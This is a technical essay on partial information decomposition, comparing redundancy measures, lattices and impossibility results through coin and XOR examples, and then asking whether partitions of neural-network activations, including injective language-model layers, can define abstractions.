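Two assumptions together rule out positive redundancy about the AND of independent sources X₁ and X₂. The first is that independent sources share no information about a target that consists of the pair (X₁, X₂). The second is that making a target finer never lowers the redundancy. The pair is finer than the AND, so the redundancy about the AND can't exceed the redundancy about the pair, which is zero.

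### What counts as redundant

Williams and Beer's measure violates the first assumption. If the target is the pair of coins, each of its four values has a surprise of 2 bits, and learning either coin's value reduces this to 1 bit. The measure therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, although each coin provides information only about itself. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure doesn't fully capture redundancy. Liardi and colleagues say that it compares amounts of information rather than content.

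Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 ways to define redundancy. Besides those based on minimum information and common information, two families start from how useful a source is for making decisions.

One definition keeps the relationship between each source and the target fixed but varies the relationship between the sources. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) study its properties in *Reconsidering unique information*. The reasoning is that the usefulness of X₁ for making a decision about T depends only on the joint probabilities of X₁ and T, and likewise for X₂. Redundancy and unique information should therefore depend only on those pairwise probabilities. Synergy is the information that the two sources together carry about T in the actual distribution, minus the smallest amount they could carry in any joint distribution with the same pairwise probabilities.

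For AND, the pairwise probabilities are also compatible with two coins that always match. Both are heads half the time, and the target is then 1 half the time. When both are tails, the target is 0. Each coin has the same relationship to the target as before, but the second coin now adds nothing to the first, so together they provide 0.311 bits. The real coins provide 0.811 bits, so the synergy is 0.5 bits and the redundancy is 0.311. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that the method can introduce correlations between the sources that don't exist in the real system, as it does here.

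The other family uses the Blackwell order. A variable Q is below X₁ in this order if someone who sees X₁ could imitate Q's relationship to the target, adding random noise if necessary. In symbols,

p(q|t) = Σ k(q|x₁) p(x₁|t)

for some table of probabilities k. By Blackwell's theorem, Q is then no more useful than X₁ for any decision about T. The redundancy is the most information about T that a variable can have while being below every source. The common-information measure has the same form, except that Q has to be an exact function of every source. For AND, the first coin is below the second, because both have the same relationship to the target. So R is 0.311 bits, although someone who sees only the second coin can't tell how the first one landed.

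The table below gives the redundancy under each approach. In the last column, X₁ is an exact copy of a fair bit T and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Redundancy (bits) | COPY | XOR | AND | Target is the pair of coins | One copy 1% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum information | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 1 | 0.919 |
| Common information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed marginals | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.919 |
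| Blackwell order | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.919 |

In the noisy case, common information has the same weakness as before. It assigns the two sources 1 and 0.919 bits of unique information about a target whose entropy is only 1 bit, so the synergy must be −0.919 bits for the parts to add up to the total.

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against some twenty properties. These are their results for one measure from each family:

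| Property | Minimum information | Common information | Fixed marginals | Blackwell order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative parts with two sources | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No negative parts with more sources | Yes | No | Not defined | No |
| Independent sources share nothing about their pair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finer target never lowers redundancy | No | Yes | No | No |
| A source has no unique information exactly when it is Blackwell-below the other | No | No | Yes | Yes |
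| Small changes in probability have small effects | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The fixed-marginals measure has 16 of the properties, the most of any measure, but it gives a full split only for two sources. Rauh and colleagues prove that no extension to more sources keeps every part nonnegative. All 19 measures are invariant under re-encoding. Several theorems show that no measure can have every property.

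Common information is sensitive to noise, but it has an advantage for defining abstraction because its redundancy always belongs to a partition that can be computed from any one of the sources.

### Three sources

Three sources form seven groups: 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23 and 123, where 12 means sources 1 and 2 together. PID labels each part by the smallest groups that provide it. A label never includes both a group and a larger group that contains it, such as 1 and 12, because anything available from the smaller group is also available from the larger one. This rule leaves 18 possible labels.

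| Label | Labels of this form | Who can read the information |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | Anyone with at least one source |
| {1}{2} | 3 | Anyone with source 1 or source 2 |
| {1}{23} | 3 | Anyone with source 1, or with both 2 and 3 |
| {1} | 3 | Anyone with source 1 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | Anyone with at least two sources |
| {12}{13} | 3 | Anyone with source 1 and one other |
| {12} | 3 | Anyone with both 1 and 2 |
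| {123} | 1 | Only someone with all three |

Each term lists the groups of people who can recover a secret, and no group can recover it without including one of them. For example, {12}{13}{23} describes a secret divided among three people so that any two can recover it but no one can alone.

These labels form the redundancy lattice. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains a group from the lower one, so {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {123} is at the top. There are 166 labels for four sources, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six.

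There are only seven mutual informations, one for each group, so the equations now fall 11 short. A redundancy measure can supply the missing values. Williams and Beer require three things of it:

- The order in which one lists the groups makes no difference.
- The redundancy of a single group is its mutual information with the target.
- Listing another group never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new group contains one already on the list.

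Redundancy can't be negative under these rules, because adding a source that never varies can only lower it, and the result is zero.

The redundancy of a label includes everything below it in the lattice. To find the part Π that belongs to the label alone, subtract the parts below:

Π(α) = R(α) − Σ Π(β), summed over all labels β below α.

Starting at the bottom and working up gives every part. This procedure is an instance of *Möbius inversion*, which recovers the individual terms from running totals on an ordered set. Its first few results are

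Π({1}{2}{3}) = R(1, 2, 3),

Π({1}{2}) = R(1, 2) − R(1, 2, 3),

Π({1}{23}) = R(1, 23) − R(1, 2) − R(1, 3) + R(1, 2, 3),

Π({1}) = I(X₁;T) − R(1, 23).

For example, let sources 2 and 3 be fair coins, and let both source 1 and the target record whether the coins differ. Source 1 determines the target, and so do the two coins together, so R(1, 23) is 1 bit. One coin alone gives no information about the target, so R(1, 2), R(1, 3) and R(1, 2, 3) are all zero. The third formula then assigns the whole bit to {1}{23}, and the fourth assigns no unique information to source 1. The minimum-information, common-information and Blackwell measures all give this result.

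### Three lattices with similar notation

The redundancy lattice is easy to confuse with the partition lattice, and both are easy to confuse with a lattice made by partitioning the variables themselves. Three coins show how different they are:

| Lattice | Built from | Size for three coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partition lattice | The eight outcomes | 4,140 |
| Redundancy lattice | Groups of the three coins, as sources | 18 |
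| Partitions of the variables | The three coins | 5 |

Even the notation overlaps. As a partition of outcomes, 12|3 means that someone can't tell outcome 1 from outcome 2. As a PID label, {12}{3} means that information is available from sources 1 and 2 together or from source 3. As a partition of variables, 12|3 means that variables 1 and 2 may depend on each other but are jointly independent of variable 3, so that

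p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁, x₂) p(x₃).

Liu, Barahona and Peach (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures on Lattices for Higher-Order Interactions*, use partitions of the variables to define *Streitberg information*. It measures how strongly a set of variables interact as a whole, and unlike PID, it doesn't single out one of them as the target. Four variables have 15 partitions, including 12|34, which describes two separate pairs. Liu and colleagues show that many common measures miss some interactions among four or more variables. Some use only part of the partition lattice, while others compare probability distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice in information theory, which makes them miss whole groups of interactions. Streitberg information uses the full lattice and a broader class of divergences. Liu and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and applied it to stocks,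 neural signals and feature selection for machine learning.

### Parts and wholes

Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, start with the parts, whereas Williams and Beer start with redundancy and obtain the parts by subtraction. For each part, Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh ask which groups of sources provide it. The empty group never does, and the full group always does. If one group provides the part, so does every group that contains that group.

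With two sources, the rules leave only the answers for X₁ alone and X₂ alone undetermined, so there are four combinations: redundancy, synergy and the two kinds of unique information. With three sources, 20 patterns of answers satisfy the rule about larger groups. The rules for the empty and full groups exclude the two patterns in which every group has the same answer, and the other 18 correspond to the labels in the redundancy lattice.

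Gutknecht and colleagues then assume that any larger quantity is the sum of its parts, and that the redundancy of several groups consists of the parts that belong to all of them. Most of Williams and Beer's requirements follow from this, but not the requirement that listing another group never increases redundancy. Listing another group can remove parts from the sum, and if one of those parts is negative, the sum can go up. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out this requirement so that its definition covers measures with negative parts.

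Starting from the parts also shows that redundancy has no special status. One could instead measure the information that none of the listed groups provides, and this would also determine the 18 parts uniquely. Synergy does not work if it is defined as information that becomes available only when all the listed groups come together. With three sources, the synergy of the three single sources and the synergy of the three pairs are both the part {123}, so two of the equations are the same and there are too few to determine all the parts. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) likewise treats redundancy as only one of several concepts on which a split can be based.

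The labels can also be read as logical statements, so that {1}{23} means "source 1, or both source 2 and source 3". Statements lower in the lattice are weaker. The join of two labels corresponds to "and", and the meet corresponds to "or". Since "and" and "or" distribute over each other, the redundancy lattice is distributive, unlike the partition lattice.

Gutknecht and colleagues use this logic to derive a redundancy measure called shared exclusions. Suppose the first coin lands heads and the second tails. A conclusion follows from each of these facts separately exactly when it follows from "the first is heads or the second is tails". So they define the redundancy as the information in that weaker statement, averaged over the outcomes. For AND, the statements change the probability of the correct answer as follows:

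| Coins | Statement | Probability of the correct AND | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | First heads or second heads | 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.415 |
| HT | First heads or second tails | 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| TH | First tails or second heads | 3/4 to 2/3 | −0.170 |
| TT | First tails or second tails | 3/4 to 1 | 0.415 |

The average is 0.123 bits. Each coin then has 0.189 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.311 bits. This gives a third decomposition of AND, between the other two.

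This measure also disagrees with the others about XOR. If both coins land heads, the statement "the first is heads or the second is heads" leaves three outcomes, and in two of them the coins differ. The probability of the correct answer, that the coins match, therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same drop occurs for every other outcome, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Supporters of such measures interpret negative values as misinformation, since the statement makes the correct answer seem less likely. This reasonably describes one observer's beliefs, but it is hard to see what a concept with −0.585 bits of information would be.

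### Amounts without variables

The redundant, unique and synergistic parts are quantities, like mutual information, and need not correspond to any variable. Treating them as abstractions requires finding a variable for each one.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a post about learning hierarchies of abstractions, attempts such a split. For every subset of a set of variables, it constructs a new variable containing the information that all members of the subset share. It then removes from each new variable whatever a larger subset also shares. For a list of products in a toy shop, one of the resulting factors might mark an item as a product, and another might narrow "product" to "toy".

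The post acknowledges that the second factor may mean nothing by itself. It is the correction to "product" that remains after the subtraction, and only adding it to "product" gives the concept "toy". So even if every part has a variable, the individual parts may not be the concepts people use.

Synergy causes a further problem, double counting. The synergistic variable for two fair coins is their xor, and adding it to the coins gives three one-bit variables for a system with only 2 bits of entropy. PID avoids this because it subtracts amounts of information without having to remove anything from the coins.

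## Whether the split survives a change of variables

Ann sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and they want to know whether the coins differ. Neither can tell alone, so PID counts the answer as 1 bit of synergy. If Ben swaps the names of heads and tails, the split stays the same. The standard measures are all invariant under this kind of re-encoding because they use only the probabilities of the values.

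Now suppose that Ben doesn't see the second coin but learns whether the two coins differ. Ann and Ben together know exactly what they knew before, since Ann's coin and what Ben learned determine the second coin. But Ben no longer needs Ann to know whether the coins differ, so that bit is now unique to him.

### Mixing the sources

Let Y and Z be the two coins, with heads = 1 and tails = 0, and let the target be X = Y xor Z. The pairs (Y, Z) and (Y, X) both separate all four outcomes, so they have the same joint partition. But X is not a relabelling of Z, because X also depends on Y.

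A rotation changes the split again. If two neurons have activities Y and Z, rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these to (Y + Z)/√2 and (Z − Y)/√2. The coins differ exactly when the first activity is 1/√2, and they match exactly when the second is 0. Each neuron now determines the target on its own, so the bit is redundant.

| Sources | Redundant (bits) | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergistic |
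|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y and X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (Y + Z)/√2 and (Z − Y)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no part can be negative, each row has only one possible split. The split also changes under measures that allow negative parts. For example, shared exclusions gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits for Y and Z and 0.415 bits for Y and X. No redundancy measure can keep the split the same, because a source's redundant and unique information must add up to its mutual information with the target, which is 0 for Z and 1 bit for X.

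If the sources are people or separate instruments, the change makes sense, because different people can now answer the question. But a layer of a neural network has no such natural division. Rotating the layer and adjusting the next one to compensate leaves the network's output the same, yet it can turn purely synergistic information into purely redundant information. A PID therefore describes a system relative to a prior choice of parts, so a claim that a network encodes a concept synergistically needs to specify those parts.

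PID treats the target as a single variable. If the target is the pair (Y, Z), rewriting it as (Y, X) only relabels its four values, so re-encoding invariance requires the split to stay the same. This requirement leads to contradictions.

### Three separate bits in a two-bit system

Suppose the sources are two fair coins and their xor, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the sources determine the third, so the target has an entropy of 2 bits. Rauh and colleagues used this system to show that three assumptions conflict:

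- No part is negative.
- Independent sources share no information about a target that consists of the pair of them.
- Relabelling a source or the target changes nothing.

The first coin and the xor are independent, and the target is a relabelled version of their pair, so they share no information about the target. The same argument works for the other two pairs of sources. Each source provides 1 bit about the target and no two of these bits overlap, so the parts add up to at least 3 bits, but the three sources together provide only 2.

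The original proof used re-encoding invariance without stating it and covered exactly three sources. Matthias and colleagues make the assumption explicit and extend the proof to any larger number of sources. They also show that the proof doesn't need the rule that listing another source never increases redundancy. There is no contradiction with two sources, since the fixed-marginals measure satisfies all three assumptions.

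The minimum-information measure avoids the problem by violating the second assumption. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3}, which can be read from any single source, and 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}, which can be read from any two sources but not from one. These parts add up correctly, but it is hard to say what the bit in {1}{2}{3} could be when the sources are pairwise independent.

### One target in two orders

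Mutual information obeys a chain rule. The information that a source provides about a pair (T₁, T₂) is what it provides about T₁ plus what it provides about T₂ once T₁ is known. The *target chain rule* asks the same of redundancy:

R(T₁, T₂) = R(T₁) + R(T₂ | T₁),

where the last term is the redundancy about T₂ for each value of T₁, averaged over those values.

Matthias and colleagues prove that no PID can combine this rule with non-negativity and re-encoding invariance, even for two sources. Their proof uses the coins Y and Z as sources and a target made up of Y and X.

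If we start with Y, the redundancy is 0. The second coin gives no information about the first, so the coins share no information about Y. Once Y is known, seeing the first coin again adds nothing about X, so they share none about X either.

If we now start with X, neither coin alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once we know whether the coins differ, each coin determines Y, so the redundancy rises to 1 bit. The two targets differ only in the order of their components, so re-encoding invariance requires the same redundancy for both.

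Allowing negative parts is not enough to avoid this, because the proof needs non-negativity only for two special cases: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. The proof also needs invariance only under re-encodings that swap the components.

An earlier proof by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier also assumed the identity property: when the target is the pair of sources, the information the sources share about it equals their mutual information. Finn and Lizier saw their result as a difficulty for that property. But Matthias and colleagues show that the property follows from non-negativity and the target chain rule, so dropping it while keeping the other assumptions doesn't remove the difficulty.

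Any two of the three properties can hold together. The minimum-information measure is non-negative and invariant under re-encoding, and shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule and is invariant under re-encoding. To combine non-negativity with the chain rule, Matthias and colleagues construct a measure that splits the information about each component in the order listed and adds up the results. In the example, listing Y first gives each coin 1 bit of unique information, while listing X first gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

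### Equal parts with unequal totals

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, attribute the impossibility to the labels of the redundancy lattice rather than to the axioms. They consider targets made of bits, where each group of sources either determines a given bit completely or carries no information about it. The groups that determine a bit then fix its label, so no redundancy formula is needed.

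Their first system has three independent triples, each made up of two random bits and their xor. Each source holds one bit from every triple. The target consists of source 1's bit from the first triple, source 2's bit from the second and source 3's bit from the third. We can recover each target bit from the source that holds it, or from the other two sources together. The labels {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} therefore get 1 bit each, and the other 15 get nothing. The target bits are independent, so the sources provide 3 bits in total.

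In the second system, the third target bit is the xor of the first two, and the rest of its triple is adjusted to match. The same groups can still recover each bit, so all 18 parts stay the same, but the target now has only 2 bits of information. Since the same parts go with two different totals, no formula can calculate the total from the parts.

Lyu and colleagues say that this holds whatever axioms one chooses, but it depends on assigning labels bit by bit. The minimum-information measure doesn't do this, and its values distinguish the two systems. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} in both, but assigns {12}{13}{23} 2 bits in the first system and 1 bit in the second. So the theorem rules out the intuitive reading of the labels, but not every measure that uses them.

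### What each group would give up

Matthias and colleagues consider re-encoding invariance the hardest property to give up, but they see reasonable grounds for giving up any of the others. The fixed-marginals measure, for example, violates the target chain rule but can be justified in terms of decisions. They would allow negative parts if someone can explain what those parts mean, for instance as misinformation. They also don't think every measure has to assign independent sources zero shared information about their pair.

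Others, including Artemy Kolchinsky, who proposed the Blackwell-order measure, drop the requirement that the parts add up to the total. In one example, the sources are two bits that are never both 1, the other three combinations are equally likely, and the target is the pair. The sources together provide 1.585 bits, but in Gottwald and Braun's comparison Kolchinsky's parts add up to 1.837.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, change the sum in a more specific way. Their *system information decomposition* splits the joint entropy of three variables, with no separate target. It keeps the ten labels in which at least one group is a single variable. Writing Π for a part, as before, the joint entropy is

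H(S₁, S₂, S₃) = (sum of all ten parts) − Π({2}{13}).

The correction comes from the chain rule. Variables 1 and 3 together determine whatever {2}{13} contains, so adding variable 2 contributes only the part labelled {2}. Adding the variables in a different order would subtract {1}{23} or {3}{12} instead, so all three parts must be equal. For two coins and their xor, each of these parts is 1 bit and all other parts are zero, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

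This repairs the count for the xor system, but the parts still depend on the choice of variables. If we replace the xor with a copy of the first coin, the joint partition stays the same, but the three equal parts drop from 1 bit to 0. The method is also sensitive to noise, because it measures what all three variables share by the entropy of their meet. If two variables are identical fair bits and the third is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time, the meet has one block and each of the three equal parts is −0.919 bits, whereas each would be zero if the copy were perfect.

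Lyu and colleagues don't expect a similar correction to work for larger systems. They propose recording relations between the parts explicitly, for example in a hypergraph, whose edges can each connect more than two items.

Matthias and colleagues object to changing the sum at all. Any information source 1 has about the target is either also available from source 2 or not, so if the "redundant" and "unique" parts don't add up to that information, at least one of them is misnamed.

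### Synergy as failed distributivity

Partitions don't combine like areas. The xor system looks paradoxical when drawn as areas, because three regions of area 1 can't fit inside a region of area 2 without overlapping. In *Synergy as the Failure of Distributivity*, Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024) trace synergy to this difference, identifying distributivity as the one law that holds for sets but not for random variables.

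On the partition lattice, one way to measure the failure is

H(X ∧ (Y ∨ Z)) − H((X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z)).

For two coins and their xor, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the same as the synergy in PID. If we use Y and X as the sources instead, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. So the difference explains where synergy comes from, but synergy still depends on which variables we choose as sources.

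This measure is also fragile because it depends on the meet. If X is wrong 1% of the time, its meet with the pair of coins has one block, and the difference drops from 1 bit to zero. The two coins together still provide 0.919 bits about X, although neither provides any alone.

### Grouping observations by what they predict

Gottwald and Braun build their decomposition from partitions that already take the target into account. The *distribution partition* of Y, written π(Y), groups outcomes whose values of Y imply the same probabilities for the target X. Causal states apply the same idea to a process, with its past as Y and its future as X. The distribution partition is never finer than the partition of Y itself, because it only merges values of Y.

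The redundancy is the information about X in the meet of the distribution partitions,

I(X; π(Y) ∧ π(Z)),

and the synergy is the gap between their join and the joint observation,

H(X | π(Y) ∨ π(Z)) − H(X | π(Y, Z)).

The information between the meet and the join is *complementary*. With ordinary partitions, the join of Y and Z is the partition of the pair, so both give the same information about X. Under distribution partitions, the pair can reveal more about X than the join does, because two observations may be uninformative separately and informative together. The pair never reveals less, since anyone who has seen both Y and Z can work out what each implies about X.

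Here are the partitions for two fair coins when the target is their xor and when it is their AND:

| | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| π(Y) | One block | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |
| π(Z) | One block | {HH, TH}, {HT, TT} |
| Meet | One block | One block |
| Join | One block | {HH}, {HT}, {TH}, {TT} |
| π(Y, Z) | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} | {HH}, {HT, TH, TT} |

For XOR, seeing either coin alone leaves the probability that the two differ at 1/2, so each coin's distribution partition has one block. Seeing both coins determines whether they differ, so the whole bit is synergy.

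For AND, the probability that the output is true is 1/2 if the first coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so π(Y) is the coin's own partition. The same holds for the second coin. The meet of the two partitions has one block, so the redundancy is 0. Their join determines the AND, so the synergy is also 0. All 0.811 bits are complementary. The first coin seen provides 0.311 bits, and the other adds 0.5. Gottwald and Braun report the same values for both targets.

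This is another answer for AND, and its lack of synergy may seem strange. When both coins land heads, each coin alone gives the AND a probability of 1/2, but together they make it certain. Gottwald and Braun count this gain as complementary because the join specifies which block each coin is in, as well as the two forecasts.

They can still distinguish AND from a target that is the pair of coins. They split the second coin's contribution into two steps, adding first the meet of π(Z) and π(Y, Z), then the rest of π(Z). If the target is the pair, this meet is π(Z), so the first step provides the whole bit. For AND, the meet has one block, so the first step provides nothing and the second provides all 0.5 bits.

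### Why unique information depends on the order

Ordinary PID assumes that a source's unique information is the same whether someone observes that source first or second. Gottwald and Braun give up this assumption. In their view, partitions represent what someone knows, and information measures the drop in uncertainty from one partition to another, which depends on the starting partition.

In the example of the two bits that are never both 1, each bit has 0.918 bits of entropy, so whichever someone sees first provides 0.918 bits about the pair. The second adds only 0.667 bits, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The redundancy given by the meet is zero, since the meet has one block. The fixed-marginals measure, however, must assign each bit a single amount of unique information. That amount is 0.667 bits, and the remaining 0.252 bits are counted as redundancy.

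Allowing the amounts to depend on the order also removes the contradiction in the xor system. In every order, the first two sources provide 1 bit each and the third adds nothing, so the total is always 2 bits and no part is negative. In Lyu and colleagues' two systems, the third source adds 1 bit in the first system and nothing in the second, so this decomposition distinguishes them.

The target chain rule still fails. If the sources are the two coins and the target is the pair (Y, X), the meet has one block and the redundancy is 0. But taking X first and then Y gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit, as in Matthias and colleagues' proof. Gottwald and Braun keep a different chain rule, which applies to a sequence of observations about a fixed target.

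The main difficulty is choosing an order, because the neurons in a layer are usually active at the same time, unlike two people who may look at their coins one after the other. The number of possible routes through the lattice also grows quickly. For three sources, Gottwald and Braun give one route with 32 steps, compared with the 18 labels in PID. They searched 200,000 examples and found six that together make every step nonzero, so no step is superfluous in general. But another researcher could choose a different route and get different parts.

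### Changing the sources again

Distribution partitions give the same three answers as PID for the sources in the opening table. When the sources are Y and Z, the bit is synergy. When they are Y and X, π(Y) has one block and π(X) is the partition of X, so X provides the whole bit. After the 45-degree rotation, both neurons' distribution partitions equal the partition of X, so their meet does too, and the bit is redundant.

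The distribution partition of the *joint* observation is {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} in all three cases. Any one-to-one change of the whole pair leaves it the same, because someone who sees everything can still predict the same things. For a network layer, this partition captures everything the layer's activity implies about a chosen target and doesn't depend on which neurons one starts with. But it doesn't divide that information between parts of the layer.

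The amount of uncertainty attributed to each part of the split can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Gottwald and Braun allow uncertainty to be measured by the expected loss on any prediction task, with entropy as one case. Suppose the target is the number 2Y + Z, which encodes both coins. Each coin contributes 1 bit of entropy, but under squared error Y contributes 1 and Z contributes 0.25, because Y changes the number by 2 and Z changes it by 1. Encoding the same pair as Y + 2Z swaps the squared-error amounts, although none of the distribution partitions changes.

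### Noise in the target and in the sources

Noise in the target does little damage. If noise flips the AND of two coins 10% of the time, the coins' distribution partitions stay the same, because heads and tails still imply different probabilities for the target, though the contributions fall to 0.147 bits for the first coin observed and 0.266 bits for the second. If the xor is wrong 1% of the time, the synergy falls only from 1 bit to 0.919 bits.

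Noise in a source can remove all the redundancy. In one of Gottwald and Braun's examples, X is a fair bit, Y is an exact copy, and Z is a copy that turns a fifth of the zeros into ones. Z alone provides 0.610 bits about X. Y provides the same bits, so most PID measures count them as redundant. But the errors leave the meet with one block, so the redundancy is zero. Observing Y first provides 1 bit, and Z then adds nothing. Observing Z first provides 0.610 bits, and Y then adds 0.390. This improves on the PID based on common information, which gives a synergy of −0.610 bits, but neither method reflects that the sources largely agree.

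The same thing happens with continuous variables. For jointly Gaussian variables in which each source is correlated with the target, Gottwald and Braun prove that redundancy and synergy are both zero unless one source determines the other exactly. By this definition, two sensors whose readings have a correlation of 0.999 therefore share no information about the target.

Synergy is fragile as well, because a distribution partition groups values only if their forecasts are exactly equal. Suppose both coins in the xor example land heads 51% of the time. The probability that the coins differ is now 0.49 if the first lands heads and 0.51 if it lands tails, and the same is true of the second. Each distribution partition therefore becomes the coin's own partition. Their join separates all four outcomes, and the synergy falls from 1 bit to zero. The first coin observed provides about 0.0003 bits,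 and the other 0.9997 is attributed to the second. An ordinary PID without negative parts would still give at least 0.999 bits of synergy.

Someone who estimates these probabilities from data will usually find small differences, and therefore no synergy, even if both coins are fair. Grouping values with nearly equal forecasts would help, but, as with grouping nearly equal partitions, the result would depend on a cut-off and small differences would add up.

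## Obtaining a partition from a trained network

The direct way to get a partition from a network is to treat its inputs as the outcomes, pick a layer, and put two inputs in the same block if they produce identical activations there. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so these partitions can only stay the same or get coarser with depth. A digit classifier's final answer divides the inputs into ten blocks, one per digit. We might hope to follow the merging layer by layer and find where the activations stop depending on the slant of a 7, and then on the thickness of its strokes.

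Nearly all the merging tends to happen at the last step, when the classifier selects the class with the highest score. Before that, nearly every image is in its own block.

### Language models keep prompts apart

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the activations at the last token to predict the next one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, so the map from prompts to these activations is injective, or one-to-one.

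The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the function can't be zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same activations. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability that any two of them share the same activations is also zero. They also show that gradient descent, the usual training method, has probability zero of moving the weights to a setting where two prompts have the same activations.

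The theorem assumes that numbers have unlimited precision, which they don't in a computer. It also has exceptions. For example, giving two tokens identical embeddings (their initial vectors) creates a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts of Wikipedia, web text and code, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They also took the ten closest prompts and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

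They also inverted the map, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions. The algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

A transformer can keep prompts distinct without being invertible in general. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer's attention, normalisation and linear layers all merge some vectors. But prompts are a finite set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where they are easy to keep apart.

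This is a serious problem for a definition based on partitions. On 100,000 equally likely prompts, an injective layer's partition has an entropy of 16.6 bits in any model, trained or untrained, and the distance between any two such layers is zero. Distribution partitions, which group activations by what they imply about a target, can't distinguish these layers either, because activations that identify the prompt imply exactly what the prompt implies. More generally, a measure that ignores every one-to-one recoding can't distinguish an injective layer from the raw input, so a useful measure has to be sensitive to some of these recodings.

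### An earlier dispute about compression

Researchers had already run into this problem with mutual information. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks learn in two phases, with the information a hidden layer carries about the input rising as the network fits its data and then falling. They suggested that this compression explains why networks do well on new data.

Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The network had 4,096 possible inputs, and its neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. They calculated the information as in the original method, by sorting each neuron's activity into 30 equal bins, and the compression phase appeared. It disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves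 positive ones alone, although the ReLU networks could generalise too.

For example, as the weight of a single tanh neuron grows during training, more inputs produce activities close to −1 or 1, which fall into the two outermost bins. The binned partition becomes coarser, and the binned information drops towards 1 bit. But tanh is one-to-one, so the exact activities still distinguish every input.

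Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a tanh network without noise, the true mutual information between input and layer is infinite for continuous inputs and almost always equal to the entropy of the inputs for discrete ones. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits throughout training, and the binned estimates approach this constant as the bins shrink. With wider bins, the estimate is the entropy of the binned partition, which falls when activations cluster.

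*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression again, using estimators that adapt to a network's activity. A later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), supports the clustering explanation. Clustering is real, and it may be closer than exact equality to what people mean by abstraction, but it is defined by distances between activations, which depend on coordinates.

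### Rounding

The simplest remedy is to round the activations and group inputs that round to the same values. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities x and y, and four equally likely inputs each put (x, y) at a different corner of the unit square. If we record only whether each neuron's activity is above 0.5, the four inputs get different records, so the partition has four blocks and 2 bits of entropy.

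Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and apply the same rule.

| Corner (x, y) | (x + y)/√2 | (y − x)/√2 | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | No, no |
| (1, 0) | 0.707 | −0.707 | Yes, no |
| (0, 1) | 0.707 | 0.707 | Yes, yes |
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | 0 | Yes, no |

The corners (1, 0) and (1, 1) now share a block, so the partition has three blocks and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the partition has changed only because someone described the layer with different axes.

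A different rounding rule doesn't remove the problem. Rounding to the nearest whole number keeps all four corners apart after a 45-degree rotation, but it merges the same two corners after a clockwise rotation of 28 degrees.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, derives a step size that is always safe. Rounding with step δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. If the closest two vectors are a distance m apart, they can't merge as long as each moves by less than m/2, which gives

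δ < m/√d.

For the square, m is 1 and d is 2, so any step below 0.707 keeps the corners apart however we rotate the axes. Above that limit, the result can depend on the rotation.

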